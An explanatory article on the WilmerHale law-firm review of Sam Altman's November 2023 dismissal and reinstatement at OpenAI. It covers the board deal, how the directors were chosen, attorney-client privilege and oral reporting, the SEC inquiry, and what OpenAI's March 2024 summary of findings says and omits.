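# The WilmerHale Review of Sam Altman's 2023 Dismissal from OpenAI

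## The firing and return of Sam Altman, November 2023

The WilmerHale review was an inquiry into the dismissal of Sam Altman as chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. OpenAI's board dismissed him on 17 November 2023 and agreed to take him back four days later. The agreement that brought him back included the inquiry and determined which directors would oversee it. WilmerHale, a large American law firm with a long record in corporate investigations, conducted the inquiry from December 2023 to March 2024. OpenAI then published a short account of the findings. In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker that no written report had ever existed.

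### A nonprofit in control of a company

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, loosely meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 its leaders thought they would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, so they set up a commercial company under the nonprofit. According to OpenAI (2019), investors and employees could earn a return only up to a cap, which for the first investors was 100 times their money. Anything beyond the cap belonged to the nonprofit.

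The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Investors and employees signed documents accepting that the mission came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial interest at a time, and those directors could not vote on decisions where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

OpenAI's board ran a nonprofit, which had no shareholders to elect directors or vote them out. State attorneys general supervise charities, but *Non-profit motives*, an article from the week after the firing, pointed out that from day to day OpenAI's directors answered only to themselves. Under the bylaws, a majority of directors could add or remove board members.

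Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI but had no seat on its board. It did have a contractual right to approve "Major Decisions", according to an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 that GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, found in early 2026 while reviewing more than 200 court documents. These decisions included changes to the company's structure, payouts to partners, and any merger or dissolution. GeekWire's examples do not include hiring or firing the chief executive, and nobody consulted Microsoft on the day Altman was fired.

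OpenAI has since replaced this structure with one it announced in October 2025 and describes in *Our structure*. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal duty to pursue a stated mission. The foundation held 26% of the corporation's shares when the change took effect.

On the morning of 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman (the company's president and the board's chair) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist) were co-founders who worked at the company. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. OpenAI later called these six the "prior board". Sutskever joined D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner in voting to remove Altman,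 which gave them the four votes needed for a majority.

### From 17 to 29 November

On the evening of Thursday 16 November, the four directors told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would be interim chief executive the next day. On Friday she called Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman he was fired. Scott wrote to colleagues that weekend that Murati "sounded like she had been run over by a truck". The directors told Altman at noon Pacific time, and the public statement went up immediately.

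In that statement, which OpenAI (2023) published on its website, the board wrote that a "deliberative review process" had led it to conclude that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The board gave no example. The directors also removed Brockman as chair but said he would keep his job under the new chief executive. Brockman and Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, resigned within hours.

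The lack of an example hurt the directors all week. They later said that there had been no "malfeasance", but they never gave a detailed account of their reasons, according to Axios' *Sam Altman to return as OpenAI CEO* (2023). The specific allegations, and the memos Sutskever had written for his fellow directors, came out only later. In an email from that Sunday morning, reprinted in Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026), Scott told Microsoft colleagues that Sutskever had been increasingly at odds with Altman, his boss, over a variety of issues. Scott was guessing from outside OpenAI two days after the firing, though he was unusually well placed to do so.

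On Saturday 18 November Microsoft prepared a new subsidiary for Altman to join. At 7:42 in the morning Nadella sent him a text to see whether they could speak. Altman was busy with a board call, so Nadella told him to ring afterwards, saying "I have one idea". At 8:25 that evening Nadella passed on a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and top lawyer. Microsoft had drawn up the papers for the subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and could file them as soon as the state office opened on Monday. Nadella later confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had estimated the cost of taking on OpenAI's staff at about $25 billion, enough to match their pay and unvested shares.

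Talks about bringing Altman back failed over the weekend. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* reports that Murati, though chosen by the board, pressed for his return while she was interim CEO. On Sunday 19 November the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Nadella announced the same night that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft. Nadella said in his deposition that this "was definitely not my preferred thing", but he thought it better than watching OpenAI's people leave for a competitor.

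Shear posted his plans at one o'clock on Monday morning. He promised to do three things within 30 days, starting with hiring an independent investigator to examine how the company had got into this position and write "a full report" (Shear, 2023). He wrote that the handling of Altman's removal had badly damaged trust. He also said that he had checked the board's reasoning before taking the job, and that the directors had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety.

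That same Monday, 20 November, employees signed an open letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had promised jobs to all of them, unless every director resigned. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* quotes their request for two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor". They also named Will Hurd, a former congressman who had once sat on OpenAI's board, and wanted Altman and Brockman back, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement*. The letter had a little over 500 signatures when Fortune (2023) wrote about it. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). One of them was Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal on Friday and now publicly apologised for it.

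The 747 signatures are poor evidence of whether Altman was honest. The directors had told the staff almost nothing, so the signatories had little to judge him on. They also had money at stake. The American law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted that the firing had disrupted a sale of employees' shares, led by the venture fund Thrive Capital, that would have valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Employees could not otherwise sell these shares, and the sale was going ahead again within days of Altman's return. The letter did show that the board might soon have almost no employees left.

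D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner held out through Monday. A person with direct knowledge of the talks told the Irish Times that they were ready to test whether people would really quit. Venture investors were exploring legal action to force the directors to reverse their decision. Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an "agreement in principle" for Altman to return as chief executive under a new initial board of Taylor (chair), Larry Summers and D'Angelo. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever would leave the board.

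The details took another week. On Wednesday 29 November, Altman and Taylor sent messages to staff confirming the new board, Murati's return to her old post and a non-voting observer seat for Microsoft. Toner, who had stepped down, wrote in a post quoted in Fortune (Robison, 2023) that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work". Her statement matches what Shear had been told before he took the job and goes against the popular reading of the week as a fight between cautious and hasty builders of AI. The directors said they had stopped trusting their chief executive.

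### The bargain

By Tuesday the three remaining directors had lost the support of the staff, the largest investor and Sutskever, but they still had their votes. Only the board could appoint new directors, so Altman could not return to OpenAI, rather than rebuild it inside Microsoft, unless they agreed to appoint their own successors. The departing directors used some of that leverage to make an outside investigation a condition of leaving, which Altman reportedly resisted at first.

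On the night of the deal, Axios reported, citing a source familiar with the matter, that the agreement included a plan for an independent investigation into the events leading up to the firing. Another unnamed source, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), said the investigation into Altman and his ouster "announced earlier this week, will continue". The only investigation announced that week was the one that Shear, the directors' interim chief executive, had promised on Monday. If the source was right, the directors were protecting an inquiry that predated the deal.

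Shear had promised a "full report". On 29 November Altman told the staff that Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo would be "overseeing an independent review of recent events", and Taylor used nearly the same words, but neither mentioned a report or said who would see the findings. Two upbeat staff messages are too little evidence to conclude that this was planned. But the directors who had asked for the inquiry were leaving, and nothing in the public descriptions of the deal gave Toner or McCauley any say over how it ended.

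The other terms were more even than they looked from outside. Altman got his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to fire him left the board. However, he and Brockman gave up their seats, and Altman accepted an inquiry into the events that led to his firing. D'Angelo, the fourth director, stayed, which a source familiar with the departing directors' thinking described to Axios as proof that they had not left empty-handed. They also secured a board on which Altman, for the moment, had no vote. Microsoft kept its partner intact and gained the observer seat.

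The new three-member board's purpose was to vet and appoint a larger board of up to nine people, a source told The Verge, according to SiliconANGLE's *It's over* (2023). Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo would therefore be choosing OpenAI's permanent directors during the investigation.

### Who chose Taylor and Summers

Taylor was a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce and had chaired Twitter's board until Elon Musk bought the company. Summers, an economist, had been Treasury secretary under President Clinton. Neither had sat on OpenAI's board before. Formally, the prior board chose them, because nobody else could. Taylor and Summers wrote in The Economist in 2024 that the former board, including Toner and McCauley, had asked them to serve.

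Text messages disclosed in Musk's lawsuit complicate this. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who left its board in 2018, sued OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft, accusing them of betraying the nonprofit's purpose. The case went to trial in Oakland in April and May 2026. One exhibit is a thread from 21 November 2023 in which Altman discussed possible directors with Nadella, Scott and, later, Smith. The first public version had many of the names blacked out. In May 2026 a GeekWire article whose headline began "Strong, strong no" reported on a version with the names restored.

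Scott used the phrase about Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business. He had suggested Bing Gordon, a venture capitalist and games executive, until Nadella pointed out Gordon's ties to Amazon, where he had been on the board for 14 years. Nadella acknowledged on the witness stand that he had objected to both Greene and Gordon because of their links to companies competing with Microsoft in AI. Other names got a better response. Scott called Belinda Johnson, Airbnb's former chief operating officer, "great". Nadella suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who later joined OpenAI's board. Smith recommended a former Disney executive and a former Netflix executive.

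Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he suggested for the board had a background in safety. Nadella replied that he had not thought safety was the problem. He wanted a board with enough maturity "to make sure that OpenAI doesn't blow up".

Later that day Altman proposed a plan to the executives at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo would form the board, Altman would be chief executive without a board seat, and Taylor would handle the investigation into the firing. Altman was therefore proposing who should run an investigation into himself. By then, if not earlier, he had accepted that the investigation would take place.

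Smith thought the plan was too risky. "Your future would be decided by Larry", he warned, calling Summers smart "but so mercurial". Altman answered that he would accept the plan, given his conversations with Summers and where things stood, adding "it's bullshit but i want to save this". He then asked, "can you guys live with it?" Nadella asked whether he could call Summers that night, and Altman gave him the number.

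In Musk's 2024 complaint, which HackerNoon reprinted, his lawyers called the new directors "handpicked by Altman and blessed by Microsoft". The texts partly support this. They show that Altman was canvassing names and Microsoft was turning some of them down, which GeekWire's reporter thought was close to a "shadow veto". Nadella answered in court that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored all his suggestions. The board was legally free to do so, but it would have taken courage while Microsoft was holding jobs open for nearly the whole staff.

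Still, "handpicked" fits Summers badly. Smith feared him because he might go against Altman, and Altman's own words suggest that he accepted Summers reluctantly. The thread does not show who first suggested Summers, but earlier that Tuesday Nadella was already asking whether a board with Summers on it was "still the plan", so the name came from some previous conversation. The word fits Taylor better. The staff had asked for him by name on Monday, and Bloomberg News had reported during the weekend that investors had him on a list of possible directors. He was the candidate of the people who wanted Altman back, and Altman proposed putting him in charge of the investigation.

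On 21 November, Shear was talking to the remaining directors while Altman was texting Microsoft, but the thread does not include what Shear and the directors said to each other about Taylor or Summers. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner may have pushed for Summers, or rejected people Altman liked better. The thread is good evidence that Altman and Microsoft helped choose Taylor and Summers, but it cannot show that they made the choice alone. GeekWire also noted that the exhibits it had read earlier in the year were a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims.

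### A committee of two and a law firm

In his message of 29 November, Taylor said that an "independent committee of the Board" would oversee the review. Lawyers usually call this a special committee, made up of a few directors who take over one matter from the full board, typically because other directors or executives have a personal stake in it. This one consisted of Taylor and Summers. D'Angelo, whom Altman had named as one of the overseers in his own message that day, was not on it. Leaving him out made sense, since he had voted for the dismissal and would be a witness to it.

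The committee's job was to hire and supervise outside counsel, a law firm that a company engages for a particular task. Outside counsel is more independent of management than an in-house lawyer whose boss reports to the chief executive, but it still works for the client. It investigates the questions the client gives it and reports its findings to the client, who generally decides what to disclose. At OpenAI, Taylor and Summers would give the firm its instructions. A lawyer who advises boards explained in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* (2023) that boards like to use law firms for internal investigations because attorney-client privilege protects the findings. This privilege lets a client keep confidential communications with its lawyers out of court.

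## How the review was set up and run, December 2023 to March 2024

On 8 December 2023 Taylor added an update to the web page with Altman and Taylor's messages of 29 November. He and Summers had interviewed "several leading law firms" and picked two partners at WilmerHale, Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin. Taylor promised an "effective and timely review". He did not say what the lawyers would look into beyond "recent events", or whether anyone outside the committee would see the result.

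### The lawyers and their client

Sahni and Levin were senior partners in WilmerHale's New York office. Sahni, a former federal prosecutor in Manhattan, was about to become the firm's managing partner, according to Bloomberg Law. His clients that year included Caroline Ellison, who had helped prosecutors convict her former boss, Sam Bankman-Fried of the crypto exchange FTX. One of their colleagues in the investigations practice, Stephanie Avakian, was a former head of enforcement at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The games company Activision Blizzard had hired her in 2021 to look into its workplace culture.

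Other WilmerHale lawyers had coached the presidents of Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania for a congressional hearing on campus antisemitism, held three days before Taylor's announcement. Both presidents gave narrow, legalistic answers, and Pennsylvania's resigned within days. Bloomberg Law presented the OpenAI job as a chance for the firm to recover from the episode. A firm that depends on work from boards has a reason to be thorough, since a botched inquiry would put off future clients, but it also has a reason to be discreet.

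Outsiders' trust in an inquiry like this depends on the directors in charge as well as the lawyers. *Investigating the C-Suite* (Murphy and Hitchcock, 2026), a guide for company lawyers handling accusations against top executives, begins with the independence of the board. Murphy and Hitchcock write that a company with no independent directors can appoint one, and they warn against hiring a firm that has previously represented the accused executive. Both are partners at King & Spalding, another large American law firm, and they describe ordinary practice rather than the OpenAI case.

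Taylor and Summers were new directors of this kind, though Altman and Microsoft had helped choose them. Taylor's startup, Sierra, also ran chatbots that relied partly on OpenAI's technology, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*. A customer of OpenAI wants the company to be stable, which is different from wanting Altman to be cleared. But the two were hard to separate in December 2023, because nearly all the staff had threatened to leave if he didn't return.

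### What the review covered

OpenAI published the fullest official description of the mandate in a summary on 8 March 2024, after the review had ended. It wrote that the Special Committee had hired WilmerHale to review the events around the removal of Altman and Brockman from the board and Altman's dismissal as chief executive. According to OpenAI, the lawyers had examined "management and governance issues" that people had raised with the prior board, plus further issues they found themselves. They had read more than 30,000 documents and held "dozens of interviews" with members of the prior board, executives, the prior board's advisers and other witnesses. OpenAI also wrote that the committee had given them "the resources and authority" they needed.

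All of this is OpenAI's account of its own inquiry. WilmerHale declined to comment when Bloomberg Law asked in December, and OpenAI did not publish the committee's instructions with the summary.

The figures give only a rough idea of how much work the review involved. In this kind of work a "document" can be a single email or chat message, and lawyers normally find the relevant ones by searching a much larger collection for names and keywords. "Dozens" could mean 24 interviews or 90, and the six members of the prior board, their advisers and OpenAI's senior executives would account for a good part of 24. Thirteen weeks is enough time to reconstruct a firing in detail, but rather short for examining how a chief executive had dealt with colleagues over several years.

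The main uncertainty about WilmerHale's mandate is which of those two jobs it had. Shortly before the summary came out, a pseudonymous writer who had followed the dispute closely posted online that the inquiry was "narrowly scoped to the firing" and that the investigators were not offering witnesses confidentiality. Both claims came from people he did not name, so they are hearsay. He was also openly hostile to Altman, and once the summary appeared he called the whole review a whitewash.

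OpenAI's own description partly supports him, because it defines the review by the events of one day in November. But the "issues" that had reached the prior board could include every complaint Sutskever had collected in his memos, and the lawyers were apparently free to follow up others, so the mandate would fit a narrow inquiry or a fairly broad one. Law firms settle the scope of such matters with the client at the start. *The Investigations Playbook*, a guide for boards from another law firm, Paul, Weiss, describes some problems that take a few hours to resolve and others that call for document collection, interviews and outside forensic accountants. The client's schedule also matters. Taylor and Summers had permanent directors to find, and a chief executive whose position would stay unsettled until the lawyers finished.

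### What a witness hears before the interview

WilmerHale's client was the Special Committee, acting for OpenAI. The firm did not represent Altman, Toner or the employees it interviewed. American lawyers explain this at the start of an interview in an Upjohn warning, named after a 1981 Supreme Court decision. The drug company Upjohn had asked its lawyers to question employees about payments to foreign officials, and the tax authorities then demanded the answers. The court ruled that attorney-client privilege could protect what employees told a company's lawyers, even if the employees were not top managers.

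In the warning, the lawyer tells the witness:

- that the lawyer represents the company and not the witness;
- that the conversation is privileged, but the privilege belongs to the company;
- that the company can decide to give up the privilege and pass on what the witness said, to a regulator for example, without asking the witness;
- that the witness should keep the conversation confidential, so that the privilege survives.

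An employee who complains about the chief executive in such an interview is therefore giving the complaint to the board, which can use it as it likes. Murphy and Hitchcock tell investigators to say that they will keep things confidential as far as possible, but never to promise absolute confidentiality. By that standard, the pseudonymous writer's informants may have been describing a normal Upjohn warning.

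Investigators can offer witnesses a little more than the minimum, for instance by agreeing not to name them to the client. If WilmerHale refused even that, witnesses had a stronger reason to hold back. OpenAI's summary does not mention the terms of the interviews. On the day it released the summary, OpenAI also announced that it was creating an anonymous whistleblower hotline, which suggests that employees did not have one during the review. This is weak evidence about the interviews, because a hotline is different from a lawyer's promise to a witness.

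Witnesses who worked at OpenAI also had to consider that Altman was running the company again. Murphy and Hitchcock advise companies to think seriously about putting an accused executive on leave when the evidence already points strongly to misconduct, when the accusation is harassment or discrimination, or when the executive is likely to obstruct the inquiry. The purpose of the November deal was to bring Altman back, so leave was never a realistic option. Murphy and Hitchcock also expect witnesses to tell colleagues, and perhaps the boss, about their interviews, even if the lawyers ask them not to. An OpenAI executive with something damaging to say had to weigh the chance that Altman would hear of it.

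WilmerHale also could not force anyone to talk. A company can tell its employees that cooperating is part of their job, but it has no such power over people who have left. OpenAI wrote that "many" employees and current and former directors had cooperated, but it did not say whether anyone had refused.

### What privilege covers and how a company loses it

Privilege protects conversations with lawyers, but not the facts discussed in them. If an executive wrote a misleading email in March and told the company's lawyer about it in December, a court can still order the company to produce the email, and an opposing lawyer can ask the executive under oath why he wrote it. The opposing lawyer normally cannot find out what the executive told the company's lawyer, or what that lawyer thought of it.

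A second rule, work-product protection, covers material that lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit, such as interview notes. A judge can set this protection aside if the opponent badly needs the material and can't get the same information any other way. Judges are much more reluctant to make lawyers reveal their own opinions of a case.

Privilege protects a spoken briefing to a committee as much as a written report marked "privileged and confidential". Lawyers also usually deliver their findings orally, at least at first. Murphy and Hitchcock recommend regular briefings in person, with interim reports only in draft and only if the committee asks for them. They want the lawyers to discuss their conclusions with the directors "before a report is generated". OpenAI describes a similar process, in which WilmerHale "briefed the Special Committee several times" on its progress and conclusions,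 but no report followed.

A client can waive privilege deliberately, by giving the lawyers' advice to an outsider, or as a side effect of using that advice in court. A company that defends itself by pointing to its lawyers' findings usually has to show them to the other side. In federal courts, a deliberate disclosure can also waive privilege over undisclosed material on the same subject if showing only part would be unfair. Announcing that lawyers have investigated and what the board then decided generally doesn't waive privilege. But the more a company publishes of what the lawyers found, the stronger an opponent's argument that it has waived privilege over the rest. Murphy and Hitchcock therefore advise companies to work out at the start whether they might want to waive privilege later, and to plan the investigation accordingly.

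The Supreme Court held in 1985 that when control of a corporation passes to new managers, the power to waive its attorney-client privilege passes to them too. Toner and McCauley had asked for the inquiry, but once they left the board they had no right to release its findings.

### One finding, delivered two ways

An invented case shows what difference the form makes. A chief executive tells his board in March that the company's largest customer has renewed its contract, although he already has an email from the customer refusing to renew. Investors buy shares in April. When the truth comes out, a committee of directors hires a law firm. The firm finds the email, interviews six employees and concludes that the chief executive knowingly misled the board, but the committee keeps him.

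In the written version, the partners deliver a 60-page report that quotes the email, summarises the interviews and states the conclusion. In the oral version, they tell the committee the same things in a two-hour meeting and take their slides with them. The minutes record only that the committee received legal advice.

The investors sue, and their lawyers demand every document about the investigation. If the report is written, the company has to list it among the documents it is withholding, with its date, authors and recipients. The investors then know it exists and can ask the judge to order its release, which the judge will refuse if privilege holds. If the report is oral, the company has much less to list, perhaps a set of minutes and some notes. The investors' lawyers can question the directors under oath, but the company's lawyer will tell the directors not to answer questions about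 what the law firm said. Either way, the investors get the customer's email, because it was never privileged, and can question the chief executive and the six employees about what happened.

A written report and an oral briefing have different consequences when the directors need the investigation for their own defence. If they argue that they kept the chief executive after taking careful legal advice, they put that advice in dispute and will probably have to disclose it. If the 60-page report advised that dismissal was unnecessary, it is the best evidence they could have, written before anyone sued. If the partners urged the committee to dismiss him, the report could ruin the defence. After an oral briefing, the directors have to testify from memory. Two of them may remember the meeting differently, and the investors will demand the lawyers' notes to find out who is right. Those notes probably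 exist, since lawyers who interview six people usually write something down.

The SEC then asks for the findings as well. A formal order of investigation lets its staff summon witnesses and demand records, according to an SEC explanation quoted in PYMNTS's *SEC Investigates Whether Sam Altman’s Politicking Misled OpenAI Investors*. The staff cannot demand privileged advice, but companies often volunteer what their lawyers found in the hope of lenient treatment. Handing over the written report is quick, and the staff can check it against the evidence. But the company then loses its privilege and the investors would get the report too, because most federal appeals courts refuse to let a company waive privilege for a regulator and keep it against everybody else. The federal appeals court that covers California took this position in 2012.

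With an oral report, the partners can describe the facts to the SEC aloud and have no written report to pass on, but this still carries risks. In a 2017 case in Florida, lawyers had given the SEC spoken summaries of their interview notes. A federal magistrate judge ruled that this was little different from handing over the notes, and that the lawyers had lost work-product protection for them. The SEC's staff also have less reason to rely on a spoken account, so they may repeat the interviews, and the company may get less credit for its help.

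A written report is therefore mainly a risk for a company that loses or waives its privilege. An oral report causes problems for the company's own board straight away. A director who joins a year later has nothing to read and must rely on colleagues' memories. If the committee publishes a summary, nobody can check it against a text the lawyers signed.

Because the lawyers gave their findings only orally, shareholders would also have far less to inspect. In The Verge's April 2026 interview *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Farrow pointed out that if OpenAI sells shares to the public, its shareholders could demand records under section 220 of Delaware's corporate law. The section lets shareholders with a proper purpose inspect a company's books and records, and privilege does not always prevent this. In 2014, Delaware's Supreme Court ordered the retailer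 Wal-Mart to give a shareholder privileged documents about an internal bribery investigation because the shareholder had shown good cause.

### The SEC's inquiry

Musk filed his first suit against OpenAI on 29 February 2024, before WilmerHale had finished its review. In the same week, The Wall Street Journal reported that the SEC was investigating whether OpenAI's investors had been misled. The SEC was studying Altman's internal communications, had sent OpenAI a subpoena in December and had asked senior officials to preserve documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *US SEC Probes Whether OpenAI Investors Were Misled, WSJ Says* (2024). SEC staff also wanted records from current and former directors, according to an extract from the Journal's report reproduced by OODA Loop, a technology and security news site.

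The prior board's public statement probably prompted the SEC inquiry. Some of the Journal's sources called the inquiry a predictable response to that statement, according to Fox Business' *SEC reportedly investigating OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s communications*. Four directors had announced that Altman was not "consistently candid" with them. He had also been raising money, so a regulator would naturally ask whether he had been candid with investors. OpenAI's shares were not publicly traded, but PYMNTS noted that the law against misleading investors also applies to private fundraising.

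The SEC's inquiry was narrower than WilmerHale's because it concerned investors and not the board. But it was stronger in other ways, since the SEC did not work for OpenAI and could compel former directors and employees to testify, while WilmerHale could only ask them.

The subpoena arrived in the same month that WilmerHale was appointed, so for most or all of the review OpenAI knew that a regulator wanted its internal records about the firing. A cautious lawyer might well have advised against writing down even harmless conclusions. This explanation is inferred from the dates, but it is a more ordinary reason for an oral report than a wish to hide something. Both motives could have been present.

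GZERO Media's *OpenAI's Altman incident under investigation*, written days before the findings, suggested that the two inquiries might soon explain why the board had fired Altman. The SEC has so far offered no explanation and announced no charges, and no outcome of its inquiry has come to light. The regulator often closes investigations without accusing anyone or making a public statement, so its silence is weak evidence of what its staff found.

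On a different matter, the attorneys general of ten states asked the SEC in May 2026 to vet OpenAI's filings for a planned share offering, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026). They cited reported overlaps between Altman's personal investments and companies that do business with OpenAI. They were worried about state pension funds, which would in effect have to buy the shares.

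### What outsiders expected in December 2023

Twelve days after WilmerHale's appointment, Bloomberg Law asked several outsiders what the inquiry was for and whether the public would learn its results. According to the article, it was unclear whether the firm would produce a written report or look more closely at OpenAI's corporate structure.

Jason de Bretteville, a partner at the law firm Stradling who advises boards, thought publishing the findings of an internal investigation was generally not in a company's interest. He said these investigations serve to find compliance failures and head off complaints that the board did nothing. A board can do both without telling the public anything.

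James Park, who teaches corporate governance at the University of California, Los Angeles, expected the inquiry to help the new board make credible decisions. He said reputation would matter for a company like OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's reporter added that companies usually prefer secrecy, but that regulators' scrutiny of OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft might change that. If the company were secretive, Park said, "It would seem like they have something to hide."

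De Bretteville and Park could both be right, since de Bretteville was describing what companies normally do and Park was describing how it would look if OpenAI did the same. OpenAI eventually released a short public summary with no underlying report, which was close to what de Bretteville would have expected. It also left the company open to the suspicion Park had described.

Simon Gaugush, a former federal prosecutor at the law firm Carlton Fields, was more sceptical about the inquiry's purpose. It felt to him "more like a showpiece", meant to restore the confidence of investors and of employees who had found Altman's removal disruptive. He had no inside knowledge of the work, which had barely begun, and a reassuring inquiry can still be serious. But most of the people he thought OpenAI was trying to reassure had wanted Altman back in November, so they needed much less persuading than the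 directors who had voted to dismiss him.

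## What OpenAI's published summary says and leaves out, March 2024

OpenAI published the result of the review on its website on Friday 8 March 2024. About half of the page's nearly 900 words announce new directors and other decisions. The rest is a "summary of findings" of roughly 400 words. Seven of its sentences, about 190 words, give the findings of a review that drew on more than 30,000 documents and dozens of interviews.

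The Special Committee, Taylor and Summers, released the summary in its own name, and OpenAI published no text signed by WilmerHale. Where the committee wrote "WilmerHale found", it was paraphrasing what its lawyers had told it. Taylor and Summers decided which conclusions to publish, though WilmerHale presumably saw the wording first, and a large law firm is unlikely to let a client misstate its conclusions in public. OpenAI confirmed that it would reveal nothing about the investigation beyond the summary, according to Axios' *Sam Altman returns to OpenAI's board* (2024).

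### The findings

The committee wrote that a "breakdown in trust" between the prior board and Altman had led to the events of 17 November. This adds little to the directors' own announcement that they no longer had confidence in him. The phrase could describe a chief executive deceiving his directors or suspicious directors misreading an honest one. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, noted the same evening that the summary did not explain where the loss of trust came from.

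WilmerHale also concluded that the directors' public post of 17 November "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". This was the summary's most favourable finding for the former directors, because many people had suspected them of hiding their real motive. But the directors could have described their reasons accurately and still been mistaken.

According to the committee, the directors did not act out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers and partners. Accounts from outside the review give good support for this on safety and pace. Shear, who had checked the directors' reasoning in November, reported much the same, as did Toner after she left the board.

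The list covers only the directors' motives. The committee wrote that worries about product safety and statements to investors were not why the directors acted, but it did not write that the products were safe or the statements true. This mattered in March 2024 because the SEC was asking whether OpenAI had misled investors. Safety and trust are also hard to separate. People familiar with the old board's thinking told Axios that its concerns were with Altman rather than the technology, but that it saw ensuring safe development as a big part of its role. A director who thinks the chief executive has misdescribed a safety test might call that a problem of trust, although it also bears on safety.

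The November statement accused Altman of not being candid with the board and mentioned none of the items on the list. Together, the findings confirm that the directors fired him because they believed this accusation.

The committee also said that the directors had expected the dismissal to ease "internal management challenges", a phrase it did not explain. The New York Times had reported one possible meaning shortly before. Its unnamed sources said that Murati and Sutskever had each gone to directors in October 2023 with concerns about Altman's leadership, and that some directors feared both would leave if nothing changed. Murati denied approaching the board. In a message to her team, which the AI blogger thezvi reprinted, she wrote that directors had asked her for feedback and that she had told them nothing Altman didn't already know. Thezvi doubted that keeping Murati and Sutskever was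 the main motive, because firing Altman was likely to drive more people out of OpenAI than it kept.

WilmerHale also found that the directors had not expected firing Altman to destabilise the company. Thezvi considered this a huge misjudgement, because Altman had a reputation for relishing such fights and the staff had little tying them to OpenAI. He also pointed out that dismissed chief executives very rarely risk wrecking the company by fighting back as Altman did.

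The summary's most specific criticism is that the prior board dismissed Altman on an "abridged timeframe", without warning "key stakeholders", without a full inquiry and without giving him a chance to answer its concerns. Few people would dispute this, since even Microsoft had almost no warning. Atkins (2026) reports that witnesses at the Musk trial later accused the board of following bad legal advice when it fired him, though experts thought poor governance was a more likely cause.

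With three months and access to the records, WilmerHale was well placed to conduct a full inquiry if the directors had not. But the committee did not name any of the management and governance issues that WilmerHale evaluated, or report the lawyers' conclusions about them.

### "Did not mandate removal"

The last finding is that the prior board "acted within its broad discretion" when it dismissed Altman, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The findings contain no other judgement of his behaviour.

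The committee's wording excludes only conduct that would force a board to remove its chief executive, such as embezzlement. It is compatible with a chief executive who had done nothing wrong, and also with one whose habit of evasive answers would have persuaded many sensible boards to dismiss him, even though they could have kept him.

The finding that the directors acted within their discretion does not show that Altman was dishonest, because American boards can usually dismiss a chief executive without proving misconduct. The committee found that the directors were allowed to fire him but not obliged to. That is true of nearly every dismissal of a chief executive, so it does not settle the dispute over how strong the case for firing Altman was.

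The committee also did not define what would have "mandated" removal. The test could have been legal, such as whether Altman had committed a crime or broken his contract, or it could have been the lawyers' view of what any responsible board would do. OpenAI's directors were supposed to put the nonprofit's mission ahead of profit, and they depended heavily on the chief executive to know what the company was doing. A board in that position might reasonably demand more candour than an ordinary company's board would. The summary does not indicate whether WilmerHale took this into account.

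### The November statement beside the summary

The table sets the claims in the statement that OpenAI published on the day of the firing against the committee's account of the review.

| Claim on 17 November 2023 | Committee's account on 8 March 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The dismissal followed a "deliberative review process" | The board acted "without a full inquiry" and without hearing Altman | Partly denied |
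| Altman was "not consistently candid" with the board | The board gave its reasons accurately; no finding on his candour | Affirmed as the reason, untouched as a fact |
| This hindered the board in its responsibilities | The board gave its reasons accurately; no finding on any harm to its work | Affirmed as a reason, untouched as a fact |
| The board had lost confidence in Altman | A "loss of trust" led to the decision | Affirmed |
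| OpenAI needed new leadership | Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and the committee had full confidence in him | Denied by the new board |
| The board expected a "seamless transition" | The board did not foresee that it would destabilise the company | Affirmed as a belief |
| Brockman would step down as chairman, for no stated reason | The review covered his removal from the board; no finding on it | Untouched |

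The board could have conducted a "deliberative review process" without a "full inquiry", though the two descriptions seem at odds. Four directors could deliberate among themselves for weeks without interviewing witnesses or confronting the person they were discussing. WilmerHale endorsed the November post's account of the board's "decision and rationales", but that endorsement did not cover the post's description of the process. The "abridged timeframe" refers to how quickly the directors carried out their decision, which they may have taken much longer to reach.

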